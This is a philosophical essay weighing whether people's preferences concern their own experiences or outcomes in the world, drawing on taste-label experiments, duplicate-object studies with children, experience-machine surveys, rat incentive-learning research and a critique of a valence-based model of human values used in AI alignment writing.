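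The stronger link with caffeinated coffee is more informative because it suggests that people with these variants aren't drinking just anything that tastes like coffee. But the link is an average over thousands of people, and it doesn't show whether they want the experience or the outcome, since someone who drinks coffee for the caffeine may want to feel alert or to actually be alert.

### When a label changes the taste

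Tea drinkers disagree about whether to pour the milk in first. Psychologists in Sheffield asked 94 people which method they preferred and then gave them a cup of each without saying which was which. 42 people correctly identified the milk-first cup and 52 got it wrong, about what we would expect from guessing. People who were sure they could tell did no better than the rest. The cup people liked more was also unrelated to the method they had said they preferred. Each person made only one comparison, so the test could have missed a few who can taste the difference.

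If someone wants the milk in first because she thinks it tastes better, but she can't taste the difference, her preference probably rests on a mistake. If she wants it that way because her grandmother did it, being unable to taste the difference gives her no reason to change her mind. Asking people whether they still cared after learning that they couldn't taste the difference would have helped to separate these cases.

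In a study published in 2004, the neuroscientists Sam McClure and Read Montague and their colleagues compared blind and labelled tastings of Coke and Pepsi. When 67 people tried both drinks without labels, the two did about equally well, according to Scientific American's *Buy This*. The researchers then told people that one of their two cups contained Coke. Both cups contained Coke, but people picked the identified one about 75% of the time, Live Science's *Cola Wars Fought in the Brain* reports. A Pepsi label did not have the same effect, according to Stanford Law School's *Neuro-Cola* (2008), an account of a talk by McClure.

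The 75% could mean that the label made the drink taste better, or that people wanted Coke for reasons other than its taste. People knew about the label both when they tasted and when they chose, so their choices fit either explanation.

In *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008) tested whether information changes the experience itself. According to Caltech's *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception*, they told 20 volunteers in a brain scanner that they would taste five wines, priced from $5 to $90 a bottle. There were actually only three wines, two of which appeared twice at different prices. Volunteers liked one of these much better as a $90 wine than as a $10 wine. Higher prices also went with more activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area that many neuroscientists think tracks how pleasant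 an experience is. When the volunteers later tasted the samples without prices, they liked the cheapest wine best.

Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, said that the brain activity was the only hard finding. He said they had no hard evidence of greater pleasure, though he found it difficult to believe that the experience had stayed the same.

Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, replicated the effect of price on ratings with 30 people. A week after the scans, the participants rated the wines without knowing the prices and gave them an average of 5.03. The average was 5.21 with a stated price of €18 and 4.19 with a price of €3, so most of the effect came from the low price making the wine seem worse. Having to pay for the wine made no difference, which suggests that participants weren't simply rating value for money.

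Beliefs about a drink don't completely determine how it tastes, though. In a field experiment described in *Price Information Influences the Subjective Experience of Wine*, 140 people tasted cheap, mid-priced and expensive wines with true prices, false prices or no prices. They rated the more expensive wines as more intense in all three conditions.

Together, the wine studies make it likely that what people believe about a drink can change how it tastes to them. This supports the experience reading, because someone who prefers one label to another on the same liquid may be choosing the drink that will taste better to her. A label experiment therefore tests indifference only if the researchers match the experience as well as the liquid.

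Giving people drinks they rate as equally pleasant may not be enough to give them the same experience. *What Can the Brain Teach Us about Winemaking?* compared wines with more and less alcohol that people had rated as equally pleasant, and found different brain responses. Different brain activity doesn't have to mean a different experience, but two drinks with the same rating could still feel different.

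### Paying more for the coffee that tastes worse

Researchers can make some progress by changing when people learn about a drink's source. If people find out only after tasting, the information can't have affected the taste. *Who Needs Cream and Sugar When There Is Eco-Labeling?* (Sörqvist, Hedblom and colleagues, 2013) used this idea in one of three experiments with coffee.

In all three, people tasted two cups from the same brew after the researchers told them that one was "eco-friendly" and the other was not. The first experiment resembled the cola study, because the 44 participants knew in advance which cup was supposedly which. Twenty-seven of them preferred the eco-friendly cup. Among people who scored high on a questionnaire about green shopping and recycling, 74% preferred it, compared with 48% of low scorers. On average, participants were willing to pay about 4 Swedish kronor more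 for a packet of the eco-friendly coffee than for a packet of the other, knowing that a packet usually costs about 45 kronor.

In the second experiment, 87 people chose their favourite cup before learning which one was eco-friendly. The researchers then told a random half that they had chosen the eco-friendly coffee and the other half that they had chosen the ordinary one. The 21 high scorers who were told they had preferred the ordinary coffee rated its taste higher, yet offered to pay more for the eco-friendly coffee. If there were no real premium, a result this strong would occur only about 2% of the time.

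Better taste can't explain that premium, because these people thought the eco-friendly coffee tasted worse. But taste still mattered, since high scorers who believed they had preferred the eco-friendly coffee offered a larger premium for it. This looks like the mixed case in Ana's table of crossed drinks.

The other two experiments allow a rough estimate of how much each counts. In the third, 40 people again knew the labels in advance. They rated the eco-friendly coffee 0.73 points tastier on a seven-point scale and offered 8.05 kronor more for it. People who noticed a bigger difference in taste generally offered a bigger premium, with a correlation of 0.60. The taste differences had a standard deviation of 1.47 and the premiums one of 9.23, so the best-fitting straight line has a slope of

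0.60 × 9.23 / 1.47 ≈ 3.8 kronor for each point of taste.

The average taste difference then accounts for about 2.8 kronor, leaving 5.3 kronor as the premium the line predicts for someone who tasted no difference. The same calculation for the first experiment leaves 3.6 of the 4.3 kronor. Both remainders are probably too high, because random error in the taste ratings makes the line too flat. Even if the true slope were twice as steep, 2.5 to 3 kronor would remain in each experiment.

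To check whether participants were trying to impress the researchers, Sörqvist and colleagues had half the people in the third experiment write down their answers alone and put them in a sealed box. The label made just as much difference to these people. Green attitudes no longer predicted the size of the effect, but believing that eco-labelled products generally taste better did. This suggests that the label works at least partly by changing what people expect to taste.

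The second experiment supports the view that some people want eco-friendly coffee for the sake of the environment and not for any experience, but there are other explanations. Participants never had to hand over any money, and some may have assumed that eco-friendly coffee was healthier. They may also have expected to feel guilty about buying the ordinary kind. Guilt is an experience, so someone who pays to avoid it could still have a preference about experience. The results separate the coffee's taste from its source, but buyers may have cared about the source because of how it would make them feel.

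A better version would ask people to pay for eco-friendly coffee in a café that never tells customers which kind they are drinking. If they still paid, it couldn't be for the pleasure of knowing what was in the cup. They might enjoy having done the right thing, though, and an experiment with real payments probably couldn't remove that feeling altogether.

### Copies of blankets and goblets

Possessions raise the same question without the complication of taste. Hood and Bloom (2008), in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, showed young children a machine that seemed to copy anything, but was really a conjurer's cabinet in which a hidden assistant put a matching object. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy the toy or blanket they took to bed. Most of those who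 agreed wanted the original back afterwards. Children were more willing to accept a copy of a toy they liked but weren't attached to.

Perhaps the children just didn't trust the machine with something so important, but another of Hood and Bloom's studies makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. They showed six-year-olds a metal goblet and its copy. When children heard that the goblet was special because it was made of silver, they thought the copy was worth as much as the original. When they heard that it had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II, they often thought the original was worth more. The children seem to have accepted that the machine could copy the silver, and to have understood that it couldn't copy the goblet's history of belonging to the Queen.

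The goblet study is good evidence that young children treat an object's history as important even when they can't see any trace of it. It is weaker evidence about what they want, because they were judging what the goblet was worth and may have been thinking about what other people would pay. The blanket study is better evidence about what children want, because they were choosing what to take home.

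Hood suggests that children think a beloved object has an "essence", an invisible property that the machine fails to copy. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom made it look as if a machine had duplicated a live hamster. Children aged five and six thought that the new hamster shared more of the original's physical features than its memories, which gives Hood's suggestion some support. If children think of blankets in a similar way, they may not have believed that the copy was exact. But an essence is still a property of the blanket, not a feeling in the child, so a child who wants the blanket for its essence has a preference that fits the outcome reading, even if the essence doesn't exist.

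Defenders of the experience reading can reply that a child who takes the copy to bed knows it is a copy, and may feel less safe and sleep badly. That gives her a reason to choose the original even if she cares only about how she feels. She might feel bad because she wanted that particular blanket, but years of falling asleep with it could also have trained her to feel safe only when she thinks she has it. We can't tell which explanation is right from Hood and Bloom's experiment, because the children always knew which object they were getting.

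Real replacements are even less informative, because they are rarely exact. The University of Bristol describes a girl named Laurel who lost a toy called Mouse. Someone knitted her a copy from a photograph. She was delighted with it, but she noticed the difference and never became as attached to it as she had been to Mouse.

Adults also value some originals more than perfect duplicates, and Hood and Bloom give artworks, sentimental possessions and memorabilia as examples. Hood, quoted by the University of Bristol, has gone further and said that people would prefer the original of a favourite object even to a copy that matched it atom for atom. That seems plausible, but paintings are a poor way to test it because an original usually sells for far more than a copy. An ordinary wedding ring would be better, since an exact copy would fetch the same price. Suppose its owner would refuse to swap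 it for a perfect copy even if she would then forget both the offer and the swap. Neither the price of the ring nor how she would feel while wearing the copy could explain her refusal.

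## Preferences that seem to reach beyond experience

The ring's owner would forget the swap. Forgetting can also make for a fair test of preferences that don't involve possessions. Ana again chooses between two futures that would feel exactly alike to her, but p, the part that differs, now covers everything outside her experience, not just the contents of a cup.

### Four cases unlike coffee

The first example is her husband's fidelity. In one future he is faithful for life. In the other he has an affair on business trips and Ana never finds out. Secrecy alone doesn't make her experiences the same, because an affair usually makes a husband distracted or guilty. So the tester has to add that he is just as affectionate at home, spends no more money and brings back no infection. Ana's experience of the marriage is then the same in both futures. If she still prefers the first, her preference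 isn't only about what being married feels like. The tester can also add a holiday to the second future. If she still chooses the first, she values fidelity enough to give up a holiday for it.

Suppose Ana talks to a stranger on a train who is on his way to hospital. She gets off, never hears of him again and forgets him within a month. In one future he recovers and lives happily, and in the other he dies in pain. Her own experiences are the same in both, but it would be odd if she didn't care which happened. If she prefers his recovery, she wants something besides her own experiences. She might still think that only experiences matter, whoever has them, because the two futures differ in his. Testing that wider claim requires a case where everyone's experiences match. The affair could be one if the husband and everyone else involved were equally happy either way.

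Suppose a mathematician spends six years on a proof that is correct in one possible future and flawed in another. Nobody notices the error until long after her death, so she gets the same praise and feels the same satisfaction in both. If she prefers the first future, she wants her theorem to be proved and not just to feel that she has proved it. Other comparisons can show more precisely what she wants. The proof might be correct in both futures, but in one of them a forgotten manuscript contains the same proof from a century earlier, or a colleague quietly repaired a gap before publication. She may care about being right, being first or having done the work herself, and a person could easily care about one of these without the others.

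Finally, a dying man makes a friend promise to burn his letters unread. After the man dies, the friend either keeps the promise or reads the letters before burning them and tells no one. The man's life is the same in both cases, including the comfort he takes in his friend's word. If death ends experience, the tester doesn't need to suppose that the man forgets anything. If the man wants his friend to keep the promise, he cares about something that happens when he can no longer feel anything.

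Each of the four preferences fails the indifference test if the person still cares about the outcome when the experiences match. Whether people do still care is an empirical question, and most of the evidence is about a single thought experiment.

### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Users would choose their experiences two years at a time and believe while inside that everything was really happening. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need to stay outside to look after others. Nozick expected readers to refuse, and he concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

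The machine is an imperfect version of the indifference test because it offers better experiences than real life. Anyone who refuses is giving up pleasure for something else, which is stronger evidence against the experience reading than a preference between two equally pleasant lives. But someone who accepts may still care about reality. Suppose Ana puts a weight of 0.8 on experience and 0.2 on living in reality, and that real life scores 0.6 for experience while the machine scores 1. Staying is worth 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68 and plugging in is worth 0.8, so she plugs in. If the machine felt no better than real life, plugging in would be worth 0.48 and she would stay.

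Nozick thought people want to do things, not only feel as if they were doing them. He also thought they want to be a certain sort of person, and to be open to a reality deeper than anything people could build. He then imagined more machines to fill these gaps, changing one feature at a time. A transformation machine would turn someone into whatever sort of person she wanted to be, and a result machine would produce any result she would have brought about in the world. Nozick suspected that some objection would remain after each new machine. He was most disturbed that the machines would live our lives for us.

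In Nozick's second version of the experience machine, from 1989, users plug in for the rest of their lives. In the same work, he also describes a man who is deceived without a machine. Critics only pretend to admire the man's art, his partner seems faithful but has secret affairs, and his children seem to love him but detest him. He never finds out. Few parents would want this life for a child, however happy it felt.

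### What people choose when researchers ask

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) presented the 1974 version of the thought experiment to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. Many gave reasons Nozick had asked readers to set aside. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might malfunction.

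Another explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, defends this explanation and adds aversion to risk. He first tested it in a study published in 2010, which asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they were already in a machine. Did they want to leave? He gave three groups of 24 different information about their real lives:

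- Of those who heard that they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine.
- Of those who heard that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% chose to stay.
- Of those who heard nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 13% who chose reality in the first group as evidence of status quo bias. But these people were choosing between the machine and a prison, so their answers are weak evidence of the bias. The third group's answers are better evidence, because a far smaller share chose reality than in Weijers's test of the original question.

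Weijers tried to remove the bias without reversing it. He told students about a stranger called Boris, who learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Boris enjoyed himself much more in the machine, and he will forget making the choice between the two. About 55% of students said he should choose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's version. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) breaks this roughly 40-point difference into steps. Removing distracting details from the story accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and splitting Boris's past between the machine and reality for another 12.

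Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for its own sake. Stevenson (2018) reports in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* that hedonists have taken results like these to show no widespread intuition against their view.

### What status quo bias explains

Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out the argument against hedonism as an inference to the best explanation: most reasonable people prefer reality to the experience machine, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, and the best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake. Status quo bias could also explain this preference, so we can't take the 84% who preferred reality as the share of people who value it for its own sake.

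It is only a partial explanation, though. Splitting Boris's past, which removes it most directly, moved answers by 12 points out of 40. It also can't account for all of De Brigard's results, because his students had to imagine that the machine was the status quo. Those who knew nothing about their real lives had little reason to leave if they cared only about familiarity and pleasure, but 54% wanted to. Some may have been curious or hoped for something better. The groups were also small. With 24 people, a result of 54% is compatible with a true figure from about a third to about three-quarters.

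A biased preference can still be a preference about the world. Suppose a woman refuses the experience machine only because she wants to keep the life she has. Once inside, she would forget having entered, so she would never miss her old life. She wants her actual life to continue, and whether it does is a fact about the world. Her bias may be a good reason not to rely on her refusal to judge what makes a life good, but it hardly shows that she wants only experiences.

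Her family might matter in the same way. In the 2018 experiments, Weijers asked 140 Americans about a machine that offered interactions with improved versions of their favourite people, and 42% said that accepting was the best thing they could do for themselves. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered separate machines and would be out of reach whether or not they accepted. Of these, 68% said they should accept. He concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. The machine could have given the first group the feeling of family life, so those who refused for their families' sake must have wanted the actual people. But the second version also makes real life lonelier, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the experiences people expected to have.

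De Brigard mentions the online world Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. Because real people control the other characters there, it is closer to a variation Nozick considered, in which everyone shares the same illusion, than to floating alone in a tank. Nozick found the shared illusion less objectionable, but still objectionable.

Making the technology more familiar changes people's answers too. In a 2018 study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with an experience pill, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But the pill changes how people feel without changing how they perceive the world. Someone who takes it still has real friends and a real job, so she could consistently accept the pill and refuse the machine. The pill instead tests whether people want their feelings to suit their situation.

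### Two lives that feel equally good

In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) argued that Weijers's 55% could include many people who value reality but value pleasure more, like Ana with her weights of 0.8 and 0.2. He therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine and in reality. Boris had to start a new life either way, would forget choosing, and could be certain the machine would never break. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 (90%) said he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight either seemed to have ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

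This is the closest of these experiments to a true indifference test, but it is seriously flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this severely undermines the study. Rowland replies that participants also had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. He adds that indifferent people should have split about evenly between the boxes. If so, the eight answers for the machine imply that at most about 16 people, or 20% of the sample, were indifferent.

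That estimate could be too low if indifferent people used reality to break the tie. Someone who is almost sure that only pleasure matters can still choose reality in case she is wrong, because she loses no pleasure by doing so. Philosophers call this the freebie problem. Rowland's 90% therefore shows which way people lean when they give up no pleasure for reality, but not how much they would give up. Nozick's original version does make people choose between reality and more pleasure, but distractions affect the answers more. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer also worry that the real life in comparisons of this kind might seem better because it does more for other people.

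Together, the experiments make it likely that most people value living in reality to some degree, and that many would give it up for a large enough gain in pleasure. They don't support a precise figure for either.

### What people would choose and what would make them happier

Ordinary choices provide some evidence as well. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones (2012) gave about 2,700 people in three American surveys a series of choices between two options. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and one that paid $140,000 but allowed only 6. The researchers asked people which option they thought they would choose, and which they thought would give them a happier life or greater well-being on a similar measure.

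The two answers agreed about 83% of the time, and the differences followed a pattern. For example, more people chose the higher salary than thought it would make them happier. Expected happiness predicted choices better than anything else the researchers measured. Even after allowing for it, other considerations helped to predict choices, including a sense of purpose, control over one's life, social status and the happiness of one's family.

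The remaining 17% are evidence against the view that people always choose what they expect to make them happiest. They are weaker evidence against the experience reading, which covers more than happiness. A sense of purpose is partly a feeling, and so is the pleasure of high status. Family happiness is the clearest candidate for a preference about something beyond one's own experience, but people may have been thinking of how pleasant it is to live with cheerful relatives. Some of the mismatches could also be errors, since the choices were hypothetical and people sometimes answer surveys carelessly.

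The 83% isn't strong evidence for the experience reading either. People usually expect to be pleased when they get what they want. If a woman wants her daughter to recover from an illness, she will also predict that she'll be happier if her daughter recovers. Her two answers will agree whether or not she wants the recovery for the sake of her own happiness.

### The case for experience

A defender of the experience reading can start by attributing these preferences to habit. In real life, false beliefs tend to lead to bad experiences. Affairs come to light, bad proofs cause embarrassment, and friends who break promises do it again. A person who cared only about her own experiences would therefore benefit from developing a strong dislike of deception, and she couldn't easily switch it off because a philosopher had stipulated that this affair would stay secret. Her answer would then be like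 the reaction of someone who won't step on a glass floor even though she knows it's safe.

This explanation plausibly accounts for how people come to care about the truth. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein makes a related argument that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire not to plug in. But a preference that began as a means to pleasure can outlast its usefulness, and the person then wants the thing for its own sake. The glass floor also suggests a way to tell whether someone does. Most people who refuse to step on it admit that their fear is silly and would be glad to lose it. If Ana saw her wish for a faithful husband the same way, the defender would have a good case. But she probably wouldn't want a pill that stopped her caring.

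A second defence is that Ana picks the future that is nicer to think about while she is choosing. Imagining the affair hurts, and imagining a faithful husband is pleasant. *Beliefs and Utility* (2016) describes economic models in which anticipating a future event affects a person's utility now. In its experiment, most people wanted information sooner, but later information became more attractive when they could avoid dwelling on bad events. Nozick told readers to ignore any brief distress before plugging in, but such distress can still influence a choice. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people put off going to the dentist even though they know they will benefit. The indifference test equalises Ana's experience in the two futures but not her feelings while choosing, so it can't rule out this defence.

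A crossed version of the choice, built like the crossed drinks, puts more pressure on it. Suppose a father must choose between two futures:

1. His daughter thrives far away, and he believes for the rest of his life that she is miserable.
2. His daughter is miserable far away, and he believes for the rest of his life that she is thriving.

In both cases he forgets having chosen. If he cares only about his own experiences, he should pick the second future, which gives him decades of contentment. Many parents would surely pick the first. The defender can say that such a father can't bear condemning his daughter, even for the second before he forgets. But then he accepts decades of grief to avoid a moment of guilt, which is a very bad choice for someone who cares only about how he feels. It seems simpler to say that he wants his daughter to be well.

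Picking the second future wouldn't prove the opposite, because a father could love his daughter and still find a lifetime of grief too much to accept.

### Why the good news is pleasant

The defence from imagination also doesn't explain why thinking about the affair hurts. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and philosopher, made the relevant point in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), while arguing against the view that people act only for their own pleasure. He observed that we get pleasure from an external thing because we already have an appetite or affection for it. If Ana feels relieved to learn that the stranger on the train recovered, it's because she wanted him to recover. Someone who didn't care about him wouldn't feel relieved by the news. So the pleasure can't be what made her want him to recover.

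Nozick similarly says that in some cases we want the experience of an action only because we first want to perform the action. He also says that the deceived man in his example takes pleasure in his family's love because he thinks it is real, not merely in thinking that they love him.

Butler's argument doesn't work for every pleasure. Babies enjoy sweetness before they have formed any desire for sugar, and Ana could enjoy the smell of coffee without wanting coffee first. Butler used hunger as an example, but food can taste good to someone who wasn't hungry. The philosopher Elliott Sober also points out that even if a desire for food comes before the pleasure of eating, the person may have that desire only because she expects eating to be pleasant. The order therefore doesn't settle whether she ultimately cares about the food or the pleasure.

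Sober's objection is stronger for food than for the stranger. Ana can want food for the sake of its taste because the taste is pleasant whether or not she wanted the food. But the pleasure of hearing that the stranger is well mostly depends on already caring about him. A defender could still say that other people's happiness is infectious, or that years of praise for kindness have made such news feel good. But Ana will never hear the news, so she will get neither pleasure.

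Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, reached a similar view in his 2007 essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be much more fun than doing science. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would make sure never to take them, which surprised Stock. The example is an indifference test for the mathematician's preference in which the simulated experience is more pleasant than the real one.

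Yudkowsky accepts that happiness matters to him, but argues that a good feeling can be one reason for an action without being the only one. To reduce all value to happiness, one would have to show that it is the only thing anyone wants for its own sake, not just that it plays a part in every decision or even that it is the most important consideration every time. He adds that treating other people's happiness as a way to get a warm glow would make it hard to explain how we care about them at all.

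He also concedes to the other side that he wouldn't value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody would ever see them. Everything he can think of that he values involves people and their experiences somewhere. He thinks a scientific discovery has full value only if it is real and someone takes joy in it. This is compatible with the outcome reading, since Ana may want a faithful husband and still see little point in a faithful marriage that makes everyone miserable.

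One man's refusal of an imaginary pill is weak evidence about people in general, but a single sincere refusal is enough to refute the claim that everyone wants only experiences.

### Wanting something and being better off with it

Many of these experiments were about welfare. Weijers and Rowland both asked what was the best thing for Boris to do for himself, and told people to ignore the effects on his family. One philosopher answered that he couldn't ignore his own husband and son, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a failure to follow the instructions. That is reasonable if the question is what would be best for him, but if the question is what he wants, he answered it with a preference about other people.

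This may help explain a seemingly inconsistent result in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*. Some people who refuse the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. They could be biased, or they could think the machine is better for anyone's welfare but want to stay with their own families even though they would be worse off.

When people choose for others, many treat welfare as more than experience. In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Bolte and Arrieta Zefferino had participants make choices for people whose beliefs differed from the truth. Of the participants, 42% treated the other person's welfare as independent of what that person believed, 22% treated it as depending only on belief, and 29% cared about both. So about 71% gave some weight to how things really were. These results show what people think is good for others, and those judgments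 could be mistaken.

The recovery of the stranger on the train, like fair pay for the coffee farmers, needn't make Ana's own life better. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a similar case in which he wants a sick stranger to be cured, forgets him, and never learns that the cure worked. Parfit found it implausible that the cure would make his own life go better, even though it would give him what he had wanted.

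The fact that most people want contact with reality also doesn't show that it is good for them. Most people want money too, but that doesn't make money good for its own sake. Nozick thought that contact with reality is important whether or not anyone wants it, and that people want it because it is important. The experiments can't establish that claim, but the outcome reading doesn't depend on it.

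### How far the coffee result extends

If Ana is indifferent between coffee and a perfect copy, we can reasonably expect her to be indifferent in the same way about other things she enjoys without first having to care about some fact. She probably doesn't mind which fuel warms her house or what her mattress contains, as long as the comfort, cost and side effects are the same. But the coffee result gives us very little reason to expect her to be indifferent between a faithful husband and a careful liar, because her happiness in the marriage depends largely on what she believes about someone she already loves.

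A rough way to sort new cases is to ask how the person would look back on the experience if they learned the truth. If Ana found out her morning coffee had been date seeds all along, she might be annoyed, but she could still think of those cups as good drinks. If she found out about a ten-year affair, she would probably think the happy years hadn't been what she wanted, even though she had enjoyed them.

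Many everyday preferences are partly about the experience and partly about the outcome. Someone might enjoy a soup both for its taste and because her son made it, and a shop-bought copy would give her only the taste.

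## Experience as the cause of a preference and as its object

A preference about more than experience may still have started with an experience. A woman who wants the soup her son made has probably enjoyed his company for years, and without that enjoyment she might not care who made it. Psychologists have learned a fair amount about how enjoyment turns into a lasting preference, but the fact that enjoyment caused a preference doesn't mean the preference is about enjoyment.

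### How a food gets its value

In rough outline, an animal encounters something, it feels good or bad, and the animal's representation of that thing gains or loses value, which guides later choices. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, describe how much of this rats have to learn. Young rats that go hungry for the first time eat less than they need when food arrives, and work up to larger meals only with practice. Rat pups don't look for food when hungry unless they have eaten while hungry before.

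Tastes gain value in a similar way. If researchers give a hungry rat a new taste and deliver nutrients straight to its stomach, the rat later drinks more of anything with that taste and makes more of the mouth movements that go with eating. People, too, may come to like bitter coffee because of what caffeine does to them.

Psychologists test whether an animal is working for a particular food by lowering the value of that food and seeing whether the animal stops, a method called outcome devaluation. In the version that *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes, rats first learned one action that earned grain pellets and another that earned sucrose pellets. Each rat then had an hour to fill up on one of the foods, followed immediately by a ten-minute test in which it could perform both actions but neither produced food. If a rat has just filled up on grain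 and knows which action earns grain, it should favour the other one. The researchers withheld food during the test because a rat that tasted the grain again could have reacted to the taste without using what it already knew.

The psychologists Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson studied how an animal learns that a food has become more or less valuable. *Animal emotion* describes an experiment that Balleine published in 1992:

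1. Rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for a food that was new to them, either high-protein pellets or a carbohydrate solution.
2. Before the test, one group went without food and another did not.
3. In the test, the rats could press the lever but received nothing for it.
4. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others.
5. Balleine had given a further group one of the new foods earlier, while they were hungry. These rats did adjust their pressing to the food's higher value.

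The rats in step 4 needed food, but they had never eaten this food while hungry, so they had not learned how good it was in that state. Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning. According to Burton and Balleine, it also occurs when hunger changes to thirst. Rats that had learned to work for sucrose solution while hungry did not work harder for it when they became thirsty, unless they had first drunk some while thirsty. Similar results hold for warmth, sex and the effects of drugs. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* describes incentive learning in mice too, although the groups in its basic experiment had only 5 and 11 animals.

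Burton and Balleine think that eating the food produces an emotional response, and that the rat comes to value the food because of that response. This interpretation is reasonable, but the experiments measure lever presses, licks and mouth movements, and a rat can't report what it feels. At the very least, an animal often has to consume something before it will work harder for it.

### Enjoying something and coming to care about it

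A pleasant taste can cause a preference for a food without being what the preference is about, just as the sound of drops on a roof can cause a belief about the rain. Balleine's experiment doesn't show whether a rat's preference is for the food or for its taste. In either case, the rat would have to eat the pellets while hungry to learn their value, and would then press the lever more. We can learn more about people's preferences because we can ask them about cases where they would get only the outcome or only the experience.

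A simple learning rule helps here. Let V be the value a person attaches to something, and let r be how good it feels on a particular occasion. Afterwards she moves V halfway towards r:

new V = old V + 0.5 × (r − old V)

If V starts at 0 and each occasion feels like 1, V goes up to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Real learning is more complicated, but the rule is good enough for two examples.

Ana uses a jasmine bath oil three times and enjoys it each time, so V reaches 0.875. The manufacturer then replaces the jasmine with a synthetic substitute that smells and feels exactly the same. Ana reads about the change and doesn't mind. Later an illness destroys her sense of smell and she no longer enjoys the baths, so she stops buying the oil and doesn't miss it. Her enjoyment is both the cause of this preference and its object.

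Tom joins a chess club and plays Ruth on Thursdays. Three enjoyable evenings bring his V to 0.875 as well, and over the next few years they become friends. Then Ruth becomes depressed, and Tom stops enjoying the evenings. After three evenings that feel like 0, V has dropped to about 0.11. If Tom only wanted pleasant evenings, he should look for another opponent. But he wants Ruth to get better, and would still want this if she moved abroad and he never heard from her again. Enjoyment made him care about Ruth, but his preference is now for her to be well.

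Sotala similarly distinguishes values that lose their appeal once they stop leading to the original reward, as with the bath oil, from values that persist without that reward, as with Tom's concern for Ruth.

Survival alone is weak evidence, though. Balleine's hungry rats behaved as if the food were no better than before, because they hadn't tried it while hungry. Similarly, if Tom had only heard that Ruth was depressed, he might still have looked forward to Thursdays because his V was out of date. He might also keep turning up from habit, which Burton and Balleine describe as a response that a situation sets off directly, through repetition, without any thought of what it will achieve. So Tom's wish for Ruth to recover is better evidence of what he cares about than his attendance is.

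### Defining values by how things feel

Some writers on AI want to define human values in terms of feelings, partly because the same record of choices could fit many different values. Gordon Worley takes this approach in *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, where the key term, valence, means how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is.

Worley starts from a 2018 paper by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, which gives evidence that valence is a single thing in the brain. The painkiller Tylenol dulls grief and pleasure as well as physical pain. Carruthers thinks that when people imagine their options, valence lets them compare very different things on a single scale, and that it ultimately determines what they choose.

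Carruthers considers two accounts of how valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a feeling, relates to value. On the hedonic account, valence is itself value. On the representational account, which he defends, a pleasant feeling represents something as good. This doesn't require the concept of good, just as an animal can see that there are about thirty dots without having the concept of thirty. The representational account fits easily with the view that preferences are about outcomes, since what seems good can be something outside the person.

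Worley rejects both. He thinks Carruthers tries to explain valence in terms of value, which is more complicated. On his own "constructive" account, the brain builds values out of valence signals. He offers this as a sketch and says it depends on future neuroscience.

His model goes as follows. Suppose a person's brain contains many small control systems, each of which sends a signal for how good or bad things are. Write v₁ to vₙ for these signals, and x* for the world x as she perceives it. A function F combines the signals into one number:

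H(x) = F(v₁(x*), …, vₙ(x*))

She ranks world x at least as high as world y exactly when H(x) is at least as great as H(y).

If Ana's husband has an affair that she never discovers, the faithful and unfaithful futures look the same to her. Then x* and y* are the same, so H gives both futures the same number, and the model implies that she must be indifferent. But many people in Ana's position would say they prefer the faithful future. Worley considers letting the signals depend on the world directly rather than through perception, but this wouldn't help, because a brain in the same condition sends the same signals.

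One way to repair the model is to score each future by the valence Ana feels when she thinks about it, as in Carruthers's account of choice. The thought of the affair is unpleasant, so the faithful future scores higher. This seems much closer to how people decide. However, the feelings are then only Ana's way of ranking the futures, and her ranking is about whether her husband is faithful, so the repaired model no longer supports the view that her preference is about experience.

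### The objection that people want things in the world

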